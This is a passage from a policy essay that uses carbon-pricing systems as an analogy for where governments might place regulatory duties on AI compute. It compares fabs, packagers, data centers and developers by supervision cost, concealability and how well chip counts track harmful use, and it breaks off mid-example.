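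### Carbon systems in operation

Governments now collect carbon charges at many points in the supply chain. The International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum for governments that run or plan permit systems, counts 41 such systems in force in *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026). The five below show the range of choices.

| System | Who holds the duty | Emissions covered | Status in 2026 |
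|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original system | Operators of power plants, factories, aircraft and ships | About 45% of EU emissions (2019 figure) | Running since 2005, with a revision announced |
| EU, fuel system | Suppliers of fuel for road transport, buildings and small industry | Much of the fuel outside the original system | Delayed by a year to 2028 |
| Germany | Distributors of heating and transport fuel | 42% of German emissions (2023) | Running until the EU fuel system replaces most of it |
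| California | Fuel suppliers, power plants, factories and electricity importers | More than 80% of the state's carbon dioxide | Extended to 2045 |
| New Zealand | Mainly fuel importers, coal mines and gas producers | About half, because livestock emissions are exempt | Running, with slightly lower prices in 2025 |

*Regulation at the source?* (Foramitti, Savin and van den Bergh, 2021) cites the World Bank for the 45 percent figure. The California figure, which measures the reach of the state's 2006 climate law, comes from *Upstream vs. downstream CO2 trading* (Hobbs, Bushnell and Wolak, 2010).

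The number of regulated parties also varies widely. The original EU system covers thousands of sites, as well as airlines and shipping companies. Germany alone administers about 640 shipping companies, which reported roughly 11 million tons of emissions for 2024, according to the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt). California's system covers several hundred companies. In New Zealand, a handful of importers bring in nearly all the country's gasoline and diesel.

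Germany's fuel system is the clearest example of a large-scale upstream duty. ICAP's *German National Emissions Trading System* lists 2,070 regulated companies in 2024, mostly distributors. They calculate emissions by multiplying the amount of each fuel they sell by a standard factor, and independent verifiers check the results. The price rose from €25 a ton in 2021 to €55 in 2025. The 2025 price equals about 50 euro cents per gallon of gasoline. In 2026 the government is auctioning permits for €55 to €65 each. A company with too few permits owes a penalty of €100 for each ton not covered.

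According to Umweltbundesamt, the fuel system raised around €16 billion in 2025, or nearly €8 million per company. Germany's auctions under the original EU system raised about €5.4 billion. The difference doesn't show how much better the upstream system is at collecting money, because the original system gives some permits away, as the World Bank's *ETS EU* explains, while Germany's fuel system gives away none.

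Collecting the money also does not guarantee that emissions will fall. Germany's total emissions barely changed in 2025 because increases from buildings and transport, the main sectors in the fuel system, offset small declines in the original EU system. Those increases might have been larger without the charge. The German cap has also been flexible so far, so the government sold extra permits when emissions exceeded it in 2021 and 2023.

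The German system is most awkward when fuel goes to a factory already covered by the original EU system. Without an exception, the same emissions would be charged twice. The distributor can exclude the fuel if it proves that the factory has reported the emissions and that it hasn't passed on any carbon cost to the factory. Otherwise the distributor must surrender permits, and the factory can apply to get back the extra cost it paid. The charge normally applies regardless of who buys the fuel, but exempting some customers requires paperwork on individual buyers.

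An upstream system doesn't always regulate fewer parties per ton of emissions than a downstream one. China's national system is downstream and puts the duty on large emitters in the power, steel, cement and aluminum industries. According to ICAP's *Compare ETS*, the system regulates more than 3,500 companies and covers around 8 billion tons of carbon dioxide. That is about 2.3 million tons per company, compared with about 137,000 in Germany's upstream fuel system. China can regulate downstream with so few companies because it covers only very large polluters, not drivers and households.

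These systems differ in much more than their collection point, so none of them provides the kind of test that diesel taxes did. But they show that governments can run carbon charges at either end of the supply chain, and that several do both at once for different kinds of emissions.

### A simulation of upstream and downstream rules

Foramitti and colleagues used a computer model to try to isolate the effect of the collection point. The model has 30 fuel suppliers and 30 manufacturers that burn the fuel to make goods, and it runs for 200 rounds of roughly a month each.

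The companies follow rules of thumb and cannot foresee prices. They produce what they expect to sell, raise their profit margins when they gain customers, and lower them when they lose customers. Manufacturers also adopt cleaner technology when it costs clearly less than the fuel and emission charges it would save.

Foramitti and colleagues tested a tax, a permit system and a uniform quota, applying each to suppliers and then to manufacturers. They tightened each policy until it reached the same target, and repeated the experiment 64,000 times with different settings.

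When the rules covered every company, the collection point made little difference to total production or the price of goods. But a tax on suppliers reached the target at a lower rate, because each company set its price by adding a fixed percentage to its costs. With markups of 10 percent, a $10 charge on a supplier adds $11 to the price of its fuel and $12.10 to the price of goods made with that fuel. The same charge on the manufacturer adds $11 to the price of the goods. Mansur's two monopolists would not mark up the charge like this, because they choose the most profitable price instead of adding a fixed percentage. The result therefore depends on how companies set prices.

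The collection point mattered more when the rules covered only 30 to 70 percent of companies. If the duty was on manufacturers, those covered bought less fuel, so fuel stayed cheap for everyone else. If it was on suppliers, fuel prices rose for all manufacturers, so even those the rules did not cover had a reason to cut back. Total emissions were slightly lower with the duty on suppliers. In both cases, though, the rules worked mainly by driving the covered companies out of the market, which a government is unlikely to want.

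Other studies disagree about which stage has less leakage. Foramitti and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Erickson and Lazarus, which suggests that limits on fuel supply handle leakage better because they also raise prices abroad. They also cite a 2017 study of Norway by Fæhn and colleagues, which found that limits on Norwegian fuel production would cause more leakage because other countries could easily replace the fuel.

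The model is exploratory, and Foramitti and colleagues did not fit it to any particular country. It has only one kind of fuel. It leaves out end-of-pipe abatement, the main reason to charge emitters, as well as tax evasion and supervision costs, the main reasons to charge suppliers. It is therefore more useful for showing how a partial rule could go wrong than for deciding whether to charge suppliers or emitters.

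### Electricity and the cost of tracking each product

Hobbs and colleagues studied a choice California faced when designing its carbon rules. The state could put the duty on power plants or on the retailers that sell electricity to homes and businesses. Under the second option, each retailer would have to buy a mix of power whose average emissions stayed below a limit. Supporters expected this to lower bills and encourage energy efficiency.

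Hobbs and colleagues compared the two with a model of a single hour, in which customers need 2,000 megawatt-hours of electricity and emissions cannot exceed 1,100 tons. The cheapest way to meet both conditions is the same wherever the duty falls.

| Source | Electricity produced (MWh) | Tons emitted per MWh | Running cost per MWh | Price per MWh, duty on retailers | Price per MWh, duty on plants |
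|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind or hydro | 500 | 0 | $0 | $140 | $140 |
| Gas | 1,000 | 0.6 | $80 | $80 | $140 |
| Coal | 500 | 1.0 | $40 | $40 | $140 |

Replacing a megawatt-hour of coal power with gas power costs an extra $40 and avoids 0.4 tons of emissions, so the carbon price is $100 a ton. If retailers hold the legal duty, they pay more for cleaner power, and their total bill is $170,000. If the plants hold it, all power sells for $140 a megawatt-hour, and the bill is $280,000. But the plants pay the government $110,000 for permits. If the government returns that money to consumers, their net cost is again $170,000.

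The owner of the wind or hydro plant makes the same $70,000 profit in both versions. The incentive to save energy is also the same, because using one megawatt-hour less still saves $140. These results assume a competitive market, fixed demand for electricity and no imports.

In practice, the retailer version would be harder to run. Power from a wind farm is identical to power from a coal plant once it enters the grid, so retailers would need contracts showing where each megawatt-hour came from. California's spot market doesn't track the source of the power it sells and cannot set different prices by source. Owners of clean plants could earn more through private contracts, so they would have a reason to avoid that market. Hobbs and colleagues warned that this would make the market less competitive and could leave its operators with fewer plants to call on in an emergency.

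They recommended putting the duty on power plants in California and on companies that import power into the state. Imports would still need an official estimate of their emissions, so the reshuffling that Mansur describes could still happen. Hobbs and colleagues cite a modeling study's estimate that reshuffling would cancel nearly all the reductions claimed by a California-only system that tried to count emissions from imports.

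## Counting the firms and sites at each stage of AI

The argument for regulating AI chips upstream usually starts with the small number of fabs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that fewer than 20 fabs make new AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centers, about 500 of which draw more than 10 megawatts. By those figures, AI's supply chain resembles gasoline's, with few parties near the start and many near the end.

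But most of those data centers have no AI chips. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI. The chips that train and run the leading models are in far fewer buildings, and a handful of companies own most of them.

### The parties at each stage

A government has authority over a stage if the sites are on its territory or the companies have their headquarters there. The table gives recent counts, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

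| Stage | Parties | Share of AI compute | Main governments with authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of the most advanced lithography machines | 1 firm (ASML) | Nearly all new chips outside China | Netherlands |
| Advanced fabs | Fewer than 20 sites, mostly TSMC's | Nearly all new chips | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Makers of high-bandwidth memory | 3 firms | Nearly all new chips | South Korea, United States |
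| Packagers | TSMC and at least 4 smaller rivals | Nearly all new chips | Taiwan, United States, China |
| Chip designers | 4 firms | Over 90% of the leading type of packaging in 2025 | United States |
| Large AI data centers | 99 sites | About 46% in December 2026 | Mainly United States |
| Largest chip owners | 5 firms | 71% at the end of 2025 | United States |
| Largest developers | 5 firms | About 40% at the end of 2025 | United States |

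The shares overlap because the same chip may be made by TSMC, designed by Nvidia, installed in a Microsoft data center and used to run OpenAI's models. The upper and lower rows also measure different things, since fabs, packagers and designers handle new chips, while data centers hold existing ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the existing stock at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in November 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100. *Mechanisms* predicts that new chips will take more than a year to become a large part of the total.

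#### Fabs and packagers

The number of fabs depends on whether one counts each phase separately. TSMC builds its fabs in sections called phases, and Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) reports that the company is building or converting nine phases a year, up from four or five. The total could soon pass 20 if each phase counts as a fab. But Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes how TSMC runs several phases as if they were one fab, so an inspector might treat them as one site. The same question arose with gas, where one could count either wells or their operators.

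According to Epoch AI, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometer processes used to make today's leading AI chips, however that capacity is counted. The three memory makers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

A duty on fabs would cover nearly every new AI chip, but also a lot of silicon unrelated to AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 12 percent of the advanced logic silicon made in 2025. The rest was for products such as phones and laptops. The same four designers used more than 90 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Packaging is roughly comparable to oil refining, because it is the stage where the regulated product separates from everything else.

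Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that packaging is a bottleneck because ordinary methods cannot fit enough connections between the logic and the memory. TSMC's hold on packaging is also loosening. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) reports that orders are spilling over to SPIL, Amkor and Intel. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast that "CoWoS-like" processes would make up 28 percent of this kind of packaging capacity in 2026, and named the Chinese company SJ Semiconductor among the firms expanding.

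#### Data centers

The count of 99 large sites comes from Epoch AI, a research group that finds AI data centers through news reports, permits and satellite images. The biggest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equal to almost 1.5 million H100 chips. The next four belong to Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The 99 sites can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment, and with cooling and other overhead they could draw more power than New York City does at its peak.

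The 46 percent is much less certain than the count of sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent for these sites' share of the world's AI compute. The list also leans toward the United States, partly because the search began there.

Each additional site seems to add less compute to the total covered. In November 2025, 13 American sites held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the list had grown to 86 sites with 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The 13 sites added since then raised the share by 2 points. A difference that small could easily be an error in the estimates, but it fits with the largest sites being counted first. As with the smaller sources of carbon, the next site may cost more to supervise than it is worth well before coverage is complete.

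#### Owners and developers

Counting companies instead of buildings makes the end of the chain look even smaller. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, 600,000. The total of 6.1 million is about 40 percent of the 15 million delivered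 by November. These estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

Google and Meta are on both lists, so the five largest owners and the five developers are eight companies in total. All eight are American, so the US government alone could place a duty on most of the world's AI compute.

However, more than five developers could manage a very large training run. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, working at 40 percent of its top speed, would need about 73 days to match it. Any company that can rent that many chips for a few months should be counted, and the number of such companies grows as chips become cheaper. The number of developers at the frontier has stayed small because training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold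 a year since 2020.

### What supervision would cost

To apply the supervision term of Mansur's rule, suppose that supervising a fab or a large data center costs $5 million a year, which might pay for resident inspectors, cameras and an outside auditor. That amount is plausible for sites this expensive: the average site on Epoch AI's list cost about $6 billion, based on the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses to estimate construction and equipment costs.

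Supervising 20 fabs would then cost $100 million a year, and supervising 99 data centers would cost $495 million. Choosing the fabs would save $395 million a year, which is large for a regulator but small for the industry. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the five largest owners will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it in data centers. The saving is about 0.05 percent of that. Supervision would have to cost nearly $100 million a year per site for the saving to reach 1 percent.

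This comparison somewhat favors the data centers, because the 99 sites hold only about half of the world's AI compute. A government that wanted to cover more could supervise all 500 or so data centers above 10 megawatts. That would cost $2.5 billion a year, still only about 0.3 percent of the five companies' investment, though many of the visits would be to buildings without AI chips.

The assumption that every site costs the same to supervise is also doubtful. *Carbon Pricing* (Coria and Jaraitė, 2015) examines Swedish firms subject to both a carbon tax on fuel and the European permit system. Among firms with equal emissions, monitoring and reporting cost less under the tax. A data center might likewise cost more to supervise than a fab, since its chips can do different work every hour. But even if supervision cost $20 million a year for each data center and $5 million for each fab, choosing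 the fabs would save about $1.9 billion, or only a quarter of 1 percent of the investment.

If the duty fell on the five largest developers instead, regulators would have fewer parties to supervise than if it fell on the fabs. At $5 million per developer, supervision would cost $25 million a year, a quarter of the cost of supervising the fabs.

The supervision term therefore does little to settle where to place the duty for frontier AI, although it does settle this for gasoline. The United States has about 1.8 million gasoline vehicles for every refinery, but the world has only about five large AI data centers for every advanced fab. The AI ratio is much closer to the one for coal in 2009, when Metcalf and Weisbach had to look beyond the count to choose between mines and power plants, as anyone choosing between fabs and large data centers must do now.

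### Small clusters and ordinary users

The answer changes if the rule has to reach everyone who can run a powerful model. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but *The Closing Window* points out that a cluster of only a few chips can run it afterward. The next table extends the example to smaller and smaller parties, again with assumed costs.

| Who must comply | Parties | Assumed yearly cost of supervising each | Total per year |
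|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developers | 5 | $5 million | $25 million |
| Advanced fabs | 20 | $5 million | $100 million |
| Large AI data centers | 99 | $5 million | $495 million |
| All data centers above 10 megawatts | 500 | $5 million | $2.5 billion |
| All data centers above 1 megawatt | 20,000 | $500,000 | $10 billion |
| OpenAI's users | 1 billion | $10 | $10 billion |

*Mechanisms* gives a range of thousands to tens of thousands of data centers, and 20,000 is a guess within it. A 1-megawatt data center can power somewhat fewer than 1,000 H100s. Even with a much lower cost per site, supervising all of these data centers would cost a hundred times as much as supervising the fabs. At this scale AI does resemble gasoline, and the number of parties becomes a strong reason to place the legal duty upstream.

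A rule may have to cover smaller clusters over time, even if its purpose stays the same. *Mechanisms* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. The power needed would fall from about 12 megawatts to a little over 1, so in two years a rule meant to cover every developer able to train that model would have to expand from about 500 data centers to many thousands. Some estimates in *The Closing Window* are far steeper, with reductions of up to 60-fold a year. A government concerned only with the most capable models of the day could keep watching the largest sites, because whoever has the most compute can use the better algorithms too.

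The large number of ordinary users is less of a problem than it may seem, because somebody who asks ChatGPT a question is using chips in a data center, and OpenAI can refuse the request or close the account. A duty on OpenAI therefore reaches its billion users much as a duty on a refinery reaches drivers, but it doesn't reach people who download a model and run it on their own machines. Supervising them would mean monitoring private computers, and *Mechanisms* warns of major privacy problems if gaming chips ever became useful for large training runs.

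### Hiding a fab and hiding a data center

Having few sites to regulate is a separate advantage from having sites that are easy to find. The United States has more than 100,000 gas stations, but they are easy to find because every one has a sign by the road. Inspectors might never find a secret AI data center, even if it were the only one in the country.

Fabs are few and hard to hide. *The Closing Window* calls chipmaking one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. A secret fab would need lithography machines from a single supplier, specialized materials, and experienced engineers, and inspectors could look for any of these.

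The largest data centers are easy to find as well. Epoch's analysts look for rows of cooling fans, backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. But the method often starts with a news story or a company announcement, which a secret site would not have. Even public sites can be hard to interpret in satellite images. A standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch also acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts.

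The smaller sites matter because a government could split a training run among them. According to *Mechanisms*, a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a country could probably hide it. Twenty such clusters, with 100,000 chips in total, could match the Grok 4 training run in about 95 days if splitting the work made it take 30 percent longer. Clusters also get easier to hide as chips improve. Computing per watt has been rising about 1.6-fold a year, so after three years a cluster with the same capacity would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

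For these reasons *Mechanisms* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centers. The argument is strong for the case the paper addresses, a government willing to spend billions on deception. It is weaker for a domestic rule, because an American cloud company needs permits, a grid connection and customers, and would have trouble hiding a large site from its own government. *Mechanisms* concedes that watching data centers may be enough where nobody is trying very hard to hide them.

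Fabs have another advantage that applies in both cases. *The Closing Window* argues that tracking new chips is much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. A government that starts keeping records at the fab can add rules for data centers later. If it starts with the data centers, it may never learn where the earlier chips went. So the fab, or the packager next to it, may be the better place for at least a reporting duty, even though putting it there saves almost no money.

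### Depending on a few firms and governments

The fewer sites a rule relies on, the more it depends on each one. If 20 fabs made equal shares of the world's AI chips, a false report from one would hide 5 percent of new production, while a false report from an average data center on Epoch's list would hide about 0.5 percent of existing compute. A regulator could sensibly spend much more than $5 million a year on each fab to guard against this without making the supervision term large.

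Penalties are also harder to use against a company that nobody can replace. A government could close one of 99 data centers for breaking the rules, and the owner's customers would move their work elsewhere. Closing TSMC's main fabs would stop most of the world's AI chip production, so TSMC might reasonably doubt that any government would do it. The threat of a fine would be more believable, but TSMC could probably pass much of the cost on to its customers, who have few other suppliers.

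Much of this production is in Taiwan, where an earthquake or a war could interrupt it. Borecraft points out that when several fabs run at once, an accident at one doesn't stop production of a whole generation of chips. TSMC is also expanding abroad. Its plans for Arizona include six fabs and two packaging plants, and TSMC says the total investment has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion. As these plants open, the United States will gain direct authority over a stage that it must now influence largely from outside. That would make an American rule easier to enforce and leave Taiwan with less say over it.

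Most countries have no say at either end of the chain. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts only 32 countries with data centers suited to advanced AI, and more than 150 with none. American and Chinese companies run over 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. A small group of governments can agree on a rule faster than a large one. But if the rule served mainly their own interests, the countries left out would have a reason to fund their own fabs, as China already does, and there would be more fabs to supervise.

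Packaging is spreading to more companies, so a duty that named only TSMC would gradually lose coverage. Meanwhile, ownership of chips has become more concentrated, and Epoch AI expects that the top developers may use a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. If both trends continue, the number of parties to regulate will become a slightly stronger reason each year to place the duty on data centers and developers, though fabs will remain much harder to hide.

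## Testing whether the number of chips predicts harmful use

An upstream carbon charge works because the amount of fuel predicts the emissions, even for coal, the least uniform fuel. By Metcalf and Weisbach's figures, the dirtiest grade of coal releases only about 11 percent more carbon dioxide than the cleanest for the same amount of heat.

A duty on chip factories would need a similarly steady link between the number of chips and the harm people do with them. Whether that link exists depends on how many operations each chip performs and what those operations are for.

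### From chips to operations

The number of operations a group of chips performs is:

**operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Peak speed is the rating on a chip's specification sheet. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips reach in use, which is always below 100 percent because they spend part of their time waiting for data.

An H100 working with 16-bit numbers performs about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 chips rated at that speed perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the level at which the 2023 US executive order required a report.

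A chip manufacturer knows only the first two numbers in the formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same formula to estimate what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on training. They assume a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. The table shows how much the total for the same 100,000 chips can vary.

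| Utilization | Days | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30 | 0.4 × 10^26 |
| 15% | 90 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 35% | 90 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 90 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 365 | 12.6 × 10^26 |

The last total is about 32 times the first. For coal, the highest figure is only 1.1 times the lowest.

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit rating as 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit rating. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore need 73 days to match the Grok 4 training run using 8-bit numbers, but about 145 days using 16-bit numbers. Developers have little room to reduce precision further, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

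A rule also cannot treat all chips as equal. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much as its P100 from 2016 and performed 17 times as much computation per dollar, so one H100 can do about as much computation as a hundred P100s. Counting in H100-equivalents solves this problem for training but works less well for inference, which often depends more on how fast a chip can move data than on how fast it can calculate. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its capacity in operations grew only 2.6-fold, so a regulator who tracked only operations would have missed much of the growth.

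### What the operations are for

Suppose the owner of the 100,000 chips uses the 3 × 10^26 operations to answer questions instead of training a model. A model uses about two operations per active weight to read or produce one token (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). A model with 100 billion active weights would therefore process about 1.6 quadrillion tokens, or 1.6 million for each of a billion users. That is about 4 percent of the 40 quadrillion tokens that the newsletter Exponential View estimates all AI providers process in three months.

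The owner could also rent the chips to weather forecasters. The operations would help people prepare for storms and would produce no model that anyone could misuse. The chip factory's sales record would be the same in all three cases.

Real companies use their chips for a mix of purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves both outside customers and businesses that use Google's own models. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta was splitting its chips about evenly between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and ads for its users. The number of chips Meta had bought would not show how many it was using for a powerful model.

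Even among language models, the same number of training operations can produce very different abilities. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of advanced science questions, and its successor o1-high scored 77 percent, although the extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Using that extra compute for more pre-training would barely have changed the score. Some of the improvement came from letting o1-high compute for longer on each question.

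### Chips that are already installed

A new tax at the refinery soon covers almost all gasoline in use, because drivers burn most of the untaxed supply within weeks. A duty on new chips would not cover chips that companies had already installed. Epoch AI found that developers were still training frontier models on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release, and such chips stay in wide use after that.

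How much this matters depends on how fast the stock of chips is growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, chips sold after a duty took effect would make up half of all compute within about seven months and 70 percent within a year, even if nobody retired an old chip. This is faster than *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts. For a tax or a reporting duty, the gap left by older chips would close quickly while this growth lasted.

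A cap would work differently because it is meant to end the growth that closes the gap. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though some were not yet running. The stock tripled that year, so about 13 million of them were new. If governments had then frozen sales at 13 million a year, the stock would have reached about 60 million after three years, ignoring retirements. A freeze on annual fuel sales holds annual emissions steady, but this freeze on annual chip sales would have let the world's compute triple. To stop the growth, governments would have to limit sales to replacements for the chips that owners retire.

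Announcing a rule in advance also works differently for chips than for carbon. Metcalf and Weisbach want companies to expect a carbon tax, because a utility that expects one is more likely to build a gas plant than a coal plant. Chip buyers who expect a rule would naturally buy early. *The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips before it starts.

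### Training and inference on the same hardware

No stage of chip production separates training from inference the way a refinery separates gasoline from asphalt, because the same chips can do both.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. Denain and Wu found that the training runs regulators worry about, the final ones that produce released models, took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, training-data generation and models that were never released. If OpenAI's 2024 share held in 2025, final runs would have taken about 5 percent of its total compute that year. These figures measure spending, but final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of actual operations, because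 they usually keep chips busier than experiments do.

Chips can also change users without moving. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had used for its Grok models. Records kept at the fab or the packager would not have shown this change of user.

Treating training and inference alike has one advantage, because developers can partly substitute one for the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a developer can cut the compute needed for inference to a tenth by using 10 to 100 times as much for training. A rule that applied only to training would encourage developers to train less and use more compute on each answer, whereas a charge on chips would not, since they pay the same per chip either way.

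### When better algorithms get more from each chip

A more efficient car goes farther on a gallon of gasoline, but burning that gallon still releases the same amount of carbon. Engineers can therefore improve engines without weakening a carbon tax. With AI, the worry is what a model can do, which is closer to the distance driven than to the fuel burned. An algorithm that gets more ability from each operation makes a fixed number of chips more dangerous.

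Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that it halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year once later phases of training are included, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the rate might be 60-fold. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development.

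The next table starts with a model that takes 100,000 chips 90 days to train. It shows how many of the same chips a developer would need two years later to train an equally capable model in 90 days.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 25,000 |
| Study of 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 14,000 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1,000 |
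| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 40 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 28 |

Two years later, then, a regulator might need to watch clusters of 25,000 chips or just the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's current racks.

None of these estimates is solid. MIRI identifies the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, then measures how quickly that minimum falls. Epoch AI warns that this kind of estimate often rests on a handful of models and has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. On the other hand, the study of 231 models ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. About 10-fold a year seems a reasonable figure for planning, but according to its source, that estimate could change from one day to the next.

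There is some evidence that better algorithms help large developers most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360 for the largest models of 2023. For tiny training runs of 10^16 operations, the factor may have been only 20. If so, hobbyists are catching up much more slowly than the headline rates suggest. But a company with 1,000 chips would still be large enough to benefit, because it could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, and the paper finds large gains at about 10^23. Epoch AI points out that the paper's experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so its results for large models are a long extrapolation.

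Smaller developers can also benefit from compute they never bought. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with about 3 percent of the compute. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. A chip count would show that gap, but not how much MiniMax had benefited from Anthropic's compute.

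### Safeguards that a chip charge doesn't reward

A developer can train its models to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users ask, and close the accounts of people who misuse the models. These measures are end-of-pipe abatement, like the scrubber on a coal plant.

If two developers have 100,000 chips each and the charge is $1,000 per chip, both owe $100 million. Suppose one of them installs a screening system that blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests but takes 5 percent more compute to run. That developer now needs 105,000 chips and owes $105 million, so the charge adds $5 million to the cost of the safeguard.

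The charge could still reduce harm by making developers buy fewer chips. But if harm rose in proportion to use, matching the screening system's reduction in harm would require removing 90 percent of the chips, along with 90 percent of the harmless work they do. In Mansur's formula, this is the cost of forgone abatement. It is close to zero for gasoline, but could easily be the largest term for AI. No one has measured it, though, and some safeguards work much less well than their developers hope.

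In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and proposes permits for large training runs, with lower prices for developers with stronger safeguards. An independent evaluator would have to examine each developer, which can't be done by inspecting chip factories.

### Who pays a charge, and who goes without chips

In economics, it matters little which company sends in a tax, and this principle applies fairly well to a charge on chips. If a packager owes $1,000 per chip and passes it on, the server maker, the cloud company and finally the developer all face a higher price, and nobody needs to know who the final user will be.

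A small charge might have little effect while chips are scarce, though. Epoch AI reports that the leaders of most major AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get. Sellers already charging the most that buyers will pay would have to absorb the $1,000 themselves, while sellers charging less than that could add it to the price without losing a sale. Either way, the factories would still sell every chip they can make, so the charge would raise revenue without reducing computing unless it were high enough to drive buyers away.

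A ban on particular users cannot be passed on through prices. If the government forbids one company to buy AI chips, the packager cannot pass the ban on by raising its price, because a higher price would affect every other buyer too. Each seller along the chain has to find out who its customer is and what that customer plans to do. American diesel taxes had the same problem with exempt fuel, so terminals had to dye that fuel red.

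#### Two buyers and a shortage

If a government tried to avoid this by limiting the total supply of chips, the limit could affect the largest developers least, rather than most as the government expected.

Suppose an AI lab wants 80,000 chips and would pay up to $60,000 each. A group of universities wants 20,000 and would pay up to $35,000 each. The factories make 100,000 chips and sell them for $34,000 each, so both buyers get all they want.

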